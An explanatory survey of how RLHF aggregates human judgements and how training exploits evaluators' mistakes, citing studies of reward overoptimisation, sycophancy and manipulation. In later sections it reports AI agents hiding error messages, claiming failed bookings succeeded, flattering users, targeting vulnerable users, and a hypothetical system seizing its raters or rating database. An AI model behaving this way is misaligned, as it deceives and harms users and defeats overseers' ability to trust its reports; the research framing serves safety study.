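Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to some more flexible models. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) investigates whether larger reward models or better-chosen comparisons can prevent the problem. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that overrules unanimous and majority preferences less often than the usual fit does. Unanimity is rare, but if a method can overrule a preference everyone shares, minorities have little assurance that it will respect theirs.

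### Training without a single score

A developer can avoid forcing people's preferences onto one scale. Nash learning from human feedback starts with a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Two versions of the assistant then compete, each trying to write answers that people would prefer to the other's. Training aims for a policy that no other policy beats on average,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \text{ preferred to } \pi')$$

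When A, B and C form an even cycle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. If it gave A more often, a rival policy could beat it by giving C. For a single question with no limit on drift, the method matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which has the lowest distortion in the table, ignoring small terms.

But when one answer beats every other by majority vote, the policy always gives it. In the compulsory voting example, this would be A, the last choice of 40 people. The method preserves disagreement only when the majority's preferences are circular. Near-copies of an answer can still change the result, although exact copies don't. Gölz and colleagues' guarantees are also mathematical, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some work connecting alignment with these voting rules is not yet settled practice.

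### Keeping the disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the compulsory voting example, A would have a wider range than B because some people love A and others hate it. Developers could look for answers with wide ranges before releasing a system, or penalise them in training.

The researchers tested this on data in which some evaluators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model who had judged which. They then tested the model on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into saying something harmful. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of prompts. One version of their method reduced this to 13.4% by judging each answer near the bottom of its range of scores, though it was slightly less accurate about helpfulness (66.2%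 compared with 68.2%). When the same model judged answers by their average scores, the rate was 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range. This caution is itself a way of settling disagreements, because it gives strong objectors something close to a veto.

Developers can also train several reward models. In the example, one model could rank the answers A, B, C and another B, C, A. With weights of 60% and 40%, the two models together reproduce every vote. The assistant could show the student both kinds of answer, ask which she wants, or pick between them at random in proportion to the weights. But if developers group evaluators by age or nationality, they may wrongly assume that the members of each group agree. Halpern and colleagues have developed a method that instead fits a small set of models directly to the votes.

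Personal reward models go further and learn each user's own preferences. Because one user provides little data, these methods usually model her preferences as a mixture of patterns learned from many people, and estimate the mixture from a few of her choices. This works well for matters that affect only her, such as how much detail she likes. But an assistant that learns her politics may show her only what she already believes. Personal reward models also don't help when an answer affects somebody else. For example, a model trained on a man's preferences might approve of helping him track his former girlfriend's phone, even though she would object.

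### Asking the public for principles

An assistant needs some shared rules for conduct that affects other people. Developers can write these down as a "constitution", a list of principles used in training, and ask the public what should go in it. In an early attempt, Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The company produced 75 principles from their 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Most statements had broad support, though the voters fell into two opinion groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) found that a model trained on public principles showed less social bias than one trained on a developer's principles, and did as well on language and mathematics.

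*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that this process offers no formal guarantees about how it combines people's views. Another limitation is that people can vote only on the principles that reach the ballot. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes using a language model to draft candidate principles from the reasons people give for their choices. This widens the list but gives the model some influence over the wording.

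In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

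The 80% is only a rough measure of support for the Model Spec. Participants never reviewed the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted it. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes and adopted some of them, but did not check the final proposals with the participants. Participants also had little chance to weigh one principle against another. Deliberative polls try to provide that chance. In November 2025, Stanford held one in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents in small groups, with balanced briefings and questions to experts.

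*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, kept more of the disagreement. It published the criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the response should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it, while another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt, and the researchers say it often reflects the group's dominant views.

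They then asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Scores based on the criteria predicted which of two answers a person preferred slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better, on about three-quarters of pairs. The full and shorter versions did almost equally well, but this does not show that dropping the conflicting criteria was harmless, because losing a view that few people hold would hardly change how well the scores match the crowd.

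### Neutrality and legitimacy

All these methods favour some people over others. In the compulsory voting example, the same 100 rankings make B the winner under Borda count, A under majority voting, and either one under random dictatorship. *Differential Voting* (2026) therefore calls the choice of training loss, the formula that measures how badly a reward model fits the votes, a normative decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions. The evidence for this claim is strong, because changing only the rule can change the winner.

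A way of combining people's judgements does not have to be neutral to be legitimate, in the sense that those who lose have good reason to accept the result. No way of electing a parliament is neutral, for example, since the same votes can produce different governments under different systems. People who voted for the losing side can still accept the result if they had a fair say, knew the rules beforehand, kept their basic rights and can try again at the next election.

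Much current practice fails by these standards. The contractors who train a model do not represent its users, and few of the people affected know that a voting rule exists. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, argues that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the company the final say, and that such a document cannot replace democratic government. It argues, for example, that legislatures, treaties and the public should determine whether AI helps choose bombing targets. This objection concerns who has the right to decide, so a better formula for counting evaluators' votes would not answer it.

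*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving the public more of that right. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months, then select three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and public petitions. Companies seeking federal contracts would have to train models on one of the three. People in other countries would have no vote, and council members would still need a rule for choosing constitutions when they disagreed. That rule would not be neutral, but the council could publish it before voting, and a later council could replace the chosen constitutions.

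## What happens when training exploits evaluators' mistakes

However developers combine people's judgements, they usually end up with a score, and they then train the model to give answers that score highly. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With human feedback, this happens because training favours any answer that scores highly, whether it is good or just the kind of answer evaluators tend to overrate.

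### How a search finds the errors

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant whether her landlord can keep her deposit. The assistant writes 1,000 answers, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of one point.

The errors average about zero across all 1,000 answers. But the highest-scoring answer is about 4.6 points above the mean, and on average only half of this is quality. The other half is error, because an answer is unlikely to come first out of 1,000 unless the reward model overrates it.

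Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case. If X is quality and Z is error, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain would be real. With ordinary random error like this, the tenant would still get a better answer than one picked at random, and searching through more answers would still help her, though less than the scores suggest.

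Evaluators' mistakes do harm only when the errors they cause get worse in extreme answers. Suppose evaluators rarely look up the laws that an answer cites, and answers with one or two citations are usually better than answers with none. The reward model learns to score answers higher when they cite more laws. This works until training leads the assistant to write answers with twelve citations, most of them irrelevant or invented. The evaluators never saw such answers, so their comparisons could not teach the reward model to mark them down.

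Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. They had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They think errors of this kind mostly explain why too much optimisation can reduce true quality.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Measuring this effect with people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers to score highly on the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

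The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, as in the tenant's case. This moves the choice of answers away from the starting model by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the errors reduce it as d grows. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF.) With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the optimisation has gained nothing. The smaller model's score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no reason to stop.

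These coefficients are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per question. If β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 samples and tested it on up to 60,000. They found that β was lower for larger reward models and more training data also helped.

For reinforcement learning, the slightly different formula d(α − β ln d) fitted best, with different coefficients. Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty that developers use to limit drift from the starting model. At any given divergence, training with the penalty produced no more true reward than training without it. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only if developers know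 roughly where true reward peaks.

This experiment is now four years old and used models from the GPT-3 family. Newer models would not remove its other limitation, which is that the gold model's verdict counts as correct by definition. The curve therefore shows the smaller models' failures to predict the evaluator but not the evaluator's own mistakes. If the gold model overrated invented citations, its score would keep rising while the tenant's answers got worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this second source of over-optimisation.

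### What later work adds to the curve

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers collect M comparisons and allow a divergence of K, the average gain over the starting model is at most

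$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the feedback says nothing about the rest. The best the developer can do is find the top answer among those compared, and the highest of many normal draws rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p = 1 and no limit on divergence, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. That is 37% more for 500 times the data.

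Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people. For the smallest model they trained on its labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 57.1% for M itself. The pattern still held, though slightly less closely, when random noise changed a third of the labels. So collecting more data lets developers optimise further, but only slightly. Since the labels again came from a model, this experiment does not measure the effect of human mistakes either.

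The danger also depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t², one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy could give such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behave like the starting model. Its average score would rise by more than 1,000 with no improvement in quality, but its divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.02. A penalty on divergence would do almost nothing to prevent this.

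Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. With normally distributed errors, a one-in-a-trillion error is only about seven standard deviations, and the same trick would add 0.007 to the average score. Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggested that the reward models they examined had light tails, so the result describes a possible risk rather than how those models behave.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a strict test before release could rule out disaster. In one of their examples, an AI system controls two railway switches, and its values match people's on three of the four settings.

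| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the system starts out equally likely to choose each setting. Under the ideal RLHF solution, it would choose the crash 31% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, 70% with a weight of 0.1, and almost 100% with a weight of 0.01.

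Cross and colleagues prove that no test can rule out a version of this problem in a world that varies continuously. However small a disagreement the developers allow, some set of values passes the test but rates the worst possible state highest. They construct it by adding a spike to people's true values at the worst state, so thin that the test almost never samples it. Another result covers a system that cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. For instance, a restaurant system trained to value both meals served and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

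These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the thin spike as not particularly natural. Estimating the risk would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human evaluators, which the gold-model experiments leave out. They trained two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on tasks with known right answers. One picked between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

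For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

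The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program. They earned more when they were right, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
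|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more believable evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to catch.

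The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazy. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to other settings. Two of the reading evaluators' error rates were already above 40% before RLHF (guessing would give 50%), and they had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers also built the weakness into the programming reward by giving credit for passing two easy tests. As evidence that this reward resembled human judgement, they report that its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and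 another.

A later experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar combination of effects. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating of 5, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Both studies predate the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could also be harder to spot. The two studies cannot show which effect is larger.

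### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Wen and colleagues' evaluators could see everything but lacked the time to check it. Evaluators of an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, may see only a summary of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, as in Lang and Forré's later work, the evaluator rates the behaviour she believes took place.

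In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The agent can add a short command that hides error messages. When the log does not mention a program, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to her, not trying is worth 0, a failure she can see is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because she will discover it later at a worse moment. If half of all attempts succeed, the agent's honest approach is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 on average, while hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.

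But the evaluator rates what she believes happened. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, she values it at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.7, more than the honest approach. RLHF would train the agent to hide its errors, even though she dislikes hidden errors most of all. With these numbers, the honest approach rates higher only if she thinks the chance of concealment is above one in three.

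Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Suspicion causes the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. Suppose an installation normally prints nothing to the log when it succeeds, and the evaluator assumes that an empty log means the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting proving that she worked last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

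They prove that whenever RLHF in this setting prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these problems. The proof is short. Let J be a policy's true value, J_obs its value as the evaluator sees it, E⁺ her average overestimate and E⁻ her average underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The policy that RLHF prefers looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. Evaluators must therefore either overestimate it more than they do the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less at the expense of its actual performance, which is overjustification. Either can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

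A perfectly rational evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved would avoid the problem, because she would know how often silence concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They also ask whether developers could correct for the evaluator's beliefs. In small simulations, this correction produced the best policy in three out of four cases where standard RLHF had failed, though they say one of the three was luck. The remaining failure has no statistical remedy, because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Developers therefore cannot infer from her ratings how she would value each case if she could tell them apart. They would have to show her more, for example by paying for a full inspection of some tasks.

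### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of training that exploited evaluators' mistakes involved ordinary users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of what was true or good for them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

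The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Better use of memory and newer data may also have contributed.

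OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, but a simple calculation shows how a small change could tip the balance. Suppose the main signal scores candid advice 1 point above flattery, while the thumbs signal scores flattery 2 points above candour. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, candour leads by

$$(1-w) \times 1 - w \times 2 = 1 - 3w$$

With 30% of the weight on thumbs ratings, candid answers earn 0.1 more reward than flattering ones. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, and that model gives both kinds of answer equally often, full training makes candid answers 2.7 times as common as flattering ones. With 40% of the weight on thumbs ratings, flattering answers earn 0.2 more and become 7.4 times as common as candid ones. The five stars one man gave to praise for his coffee kiosk would have contributed to this shift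 toward flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence because the update had been trained partly on the same kind of approval.

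The episode supports both sides of the argument about human feedback. Training on ratings amplified a human weakness, and a test of whether users liked the model failed to catch this. But the damage was visible, people complained, and OpenAI reversed the change within days. OpenAI is describing its own mistake and calls its explanation an early assessment, so exactly how much the thumbs signal contributed is uncertain.

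### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, thinks this kind of failure would be fatal with a powerful enough system. He makes the argument in item 20 of his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online discussion between a sceptic and a defender, quotes it in full.

Yudkowsky claims that people who rate AI systems make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The model that best predicts their ratings will therefore predict the errors too. For example, if evaluators trust invented citations, an accurate model of their ratings will score those citations highly. Learning the ratings more accurately doesn't bring the model any closer to what people want. A system that maximised the ratings perfectly would look for the situations evaluators overrate most,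 and Yudkowsky concludes that this would kill the evaluators.

The sceptic asks why a slightly wrong reward model should be so dangerous. It might lose some value where it is wrong and do well everywhere else. The defender agrees that an approximation is safe if it is roughly right everywhere, but thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations, especially ones nobody has encountered yet.

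He also explains why a system might pursue ratings even if it understood what people meant by them. A capable system could have one concept of human happiness and another of the process that produces ratings. Whenever pursuing happiness and pursuing ratings would require different actions in training, pursuing ratings earns more reward, so training reinforces it. After release, the system might lock its raters into suits that press the thumbs-up button, or take over the database and fill it with approvals.

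The sceptic replies that developers would give such behaviour terrible ratings if it came up in a simulation. The defender answers that a system with a good model of its training would know that the people in the simulation were not its raters. It would leave them alone because its real raters were watching, but outside the simulation the same reasoning would lead it to seize the real raters.

The sceptic also offers a better reply. "Don't hurt people" is a simpler lesson than a detailed theory of how ratings work, so training might establish it first, and it might persist. But the sceptic sees a difficulty in getting the system to generalise from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to "don't harm people" without going so far that every lesson becomes "do what gets high ratings". Nobody in the discussion shows that training would stop at the right point.

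The argument is strong as a conditional claim. If a system perfectly maximises a score that contains large errors, it will end up exploiting those errors. But Yudkowsky's conclusion about real systems also requires that training produce a system that maximises ratings, and that nothing limit or correct it. The defender himself treats whether training produces such a system as a separate question from argument 20.

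### Containing the errors

One response is to optimise less. On Gao and colleagues' curve, a developer who stops at d = 3 gets 2.1 of the possible 2.5 and stops well before the decline. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the highest-scoring share of options. Suppose a railway system has 1,000 possible settings, and one causes a crash but has the highest score by mistake. A system that maximises the score always picks that setting, while a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% picks it one time in 100.

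That is a great improvement, but the risk is still far too high for a railway. Choosing from the top half would reduce it to one in 500 but would also give up more of the benefit. A developer may also feel pressure to abandon moderation if its rivals optimise harder.

Developers can also correct the reward model during training by collecting new ratings of the system's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would raise the final true reward by β × d × ln k. With β = 0.1, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain is about 0.7. This result assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

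It also assumes that new ratings expose the errors. They do when they come from a gold model that is right by definition. People would probably notice a tenant's answer with twelve citations and mark it down. But if evaluators believe an invented citation or can't see a hidden error message, they will reward the same mistake in the next round. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models to debate makes them less likely to exploit a flawed reward when other AI models supply the feedback. This is somewhat encouraging, but it does not show that human evaluators would benefit equally.

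Knowledge from outside the ratings can help correct errors that evaluators share. Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less after training on correct answers, and a lawyer could check the tenant's citations. But such checks, like Ghasemi and Crowley's factual tests of evaluators, help little with questions of taste or values.

### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides make different predictions about the errors that evaluators miss. After each round of training, a developer could take a random sample of the answers that evaluators approved and pay experts to check them without a time limit. If correction works, the share of approved answers that are wrong should fall over successive rounds. If Yudkowsky is right, that share will stay the same or grow even as evaluators catch fewer errors, because training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the rest. Wen and colleagues'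 experiment resembles one round of this test and its result favours Yudkowsky, but it does not show what several rounds of correction would do.

It would also help to know whether the problem gets worse as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, which is mildly reassuring. But they compared only two sizes, and they considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Repeating the comparison with current models, and with experts' verdicts instead of a gold model, would be much more informative.

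Whether a system pursues what people want or the ratings themselves is the hardest point to test. Researchers could train a system on ordinary ratings, then give it a new way to obtain high ratings without doing the work, such as access to the file that stores them. If the system edited the file, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Leaving the file alone would be weaker evidence for the other side, because the system might have recognised the test. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that it could not tell the test from real use, which gets harder as systems become more capable.

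## Systems that change what people reward

Most attempts to correct evaluators' mistakes assume that what people want stays the same while a system learns from them. But a system that talks to people every day may change what they want, and their ratings may then contain no mistake to correct.

Suppose a man has quarrelled with his brother and asks an AI assistant to send an apology. The message fails to send, the assistant tells him it arrived, and he gives it five stars. The assistant has deceived him, and he would withdraw the rating if he saw the log. Suppose instead that the assistant spends a month agreeing with all his complaints about his brother, until he no longer wants to apologise. He sincerely gives it five stars for its support, and he could reread the whole month of conversations without changing his rating.

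The two cases can overlap, because people often change what they want after coming to believe something false. If the assistant had invented an insult by the brother, the man might want to apologise again once he learned the truth. But if he now simply cares less about his brother, better information won't change his rating, because it already reflects what he wants.

### A reward function that can move

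Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the reward function fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the system change it. In their model, θ stands for everything about a person that affects how he judges things, such as his preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ is the reward function he has in that condition. An action a can change θ as well as the situation s. The total reward over H steps is

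$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

but nobody can calculate it without deciding which θ should judge each step. A developer could add θ to the description of the situation, much as one adds memory to a reward that depends on the past. Carroll and colleagues point out that this still would not settle whose judgement counts.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If he is not a conspiracy theorist, a day of this is worth −100 to him and turns him into one. Each further day is then worth +100. If the system does nothing for a day, he goes back to normal. To complete the example, suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 and the system runs for three days. The table gives the total reward for showing Bob conspiracy theories every day, under four ways of choosing the judge.

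| Objective | Who judges each day | Total if Bob starts out normal | Total if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is that day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 300 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 300 |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been that day if the system had done nothing | −300 | 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 |

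Since doing nothing scores 0, a positive total means the system should show Bob the theories rather than leave him alone. Real-time reward favours converting him because two good days outweigh one bad one. Over two days, one bad day and one good day would cancel out. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than any achievable without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

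A system that maximizes final reward would convert Bob even if it ran for a single day, because only his preferences after conversion count. A system that maximizes initial reward would not convert Bob if he started out normal, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it would try to draw him back in whenever he lost interest. Under natural shifts, the best plan for a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist is to show him the theories on the first day, while he still wants them, and then stop.

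Carroll and colleagues link these objectives to existing methods, with some simplification. A recommender system that counts clicks uses something like real-time reward. A developer who trains a reward model once and then optimises against it over long interactions may be using initial reward. Standard RLHF resembles optimising final reward, since people judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

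Bob's original self may not always be the right judge. Suppose we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which Bob dreads at first, loves once he has started, and dislikes again whenever he stops. The numbers are exactly the same, but now initial reward looks like the wrong choice because it would keep him away from something he would love. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right objective.

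### Four more objectives

They compare eight objectives in all. The other four try to restrict influence or to find a judge that everyone can trust.

The most direct restriction would let the system maximise real-time reward only if the person's reward function develops exactly as it would have without the system. This rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out teaching him anything that would change his tastes. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this restriction allows is to do nothing.

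A developer could instead make the system optimize only for the next step, so that it gains nothing from changing people in ways that raise its reward later. This prevents slow forms of influence, but not clickbait, which gets a click today and makes the user trust the system less tomorrow. A system planning one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust. A system planning further ahead would, but it would also gain from slower kinds of manipulation.

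Another option is to pick one reward function as the correct one and use it throughout. Somebody has to make that choice, and even a good choice does not prevent unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but who would hate it once he became one. A system that maximised the ambitious Derek's reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points per step by his new standards. Initial reward and natural shifts reward fail in the same way, because both use the ambitious Derek's reward function in this example.

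Their most cautious proposal is to act only if every version of the person would accept the result. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π according to θ, the policy must satisfy

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \ge EU_{\theta}(\text{doing nothing}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where no other is better for one version of Bob without being worse for another. The weakness is that the "reachable" versions of Bob include ones that only manipulation could produce. To teach Bob to check his sources, the system would need the approval of the conspiracy theorist he might have become, even if he never becomes one.

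Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks causing undesirable influence or is so risk-averse that it often allows only inaction. Their examples are tiny and use invented rewards, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it. The comparison is limited, because friends are not usually trained on millions of human ratings, as some AI systems are.

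### Training on the ratings of manipulable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on users' ratings would teach it to manipulate those users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and mostly used a separate copy of it to play the users. In each round, the model answered the simulated users, who rated the conversations, and training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

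The experiment covered four situations in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings. Users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful habit, asked for political opinions, tried to book a ticket with a broken booking tool, or wondered whether to try something harmful such as smoking. When all users could be swayed in these ways, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed.

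Most of this exploits what users already want or cannot see. The smoking case comes closest to changing the person, because the user starts out undecided. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking, which made users more likely to try it. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit this set-up is unrealistic, since they built the enjoyment into the simulation.

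The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this behaviour because it earns the most approval. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of honest advice. Giving everyone honest advice earns 980 approvals and encouraging everyone earns 20, but giving each group the response it approves of earns all 1,000. The researchers had described the vulnerable users, directly or by implication, as gullible, but the model still learned to target these users without this clue.

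Neither of the researchers' main remedies solved the problem:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it did improve the model's scores on safety tests.
- **Filtering conversations.** They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

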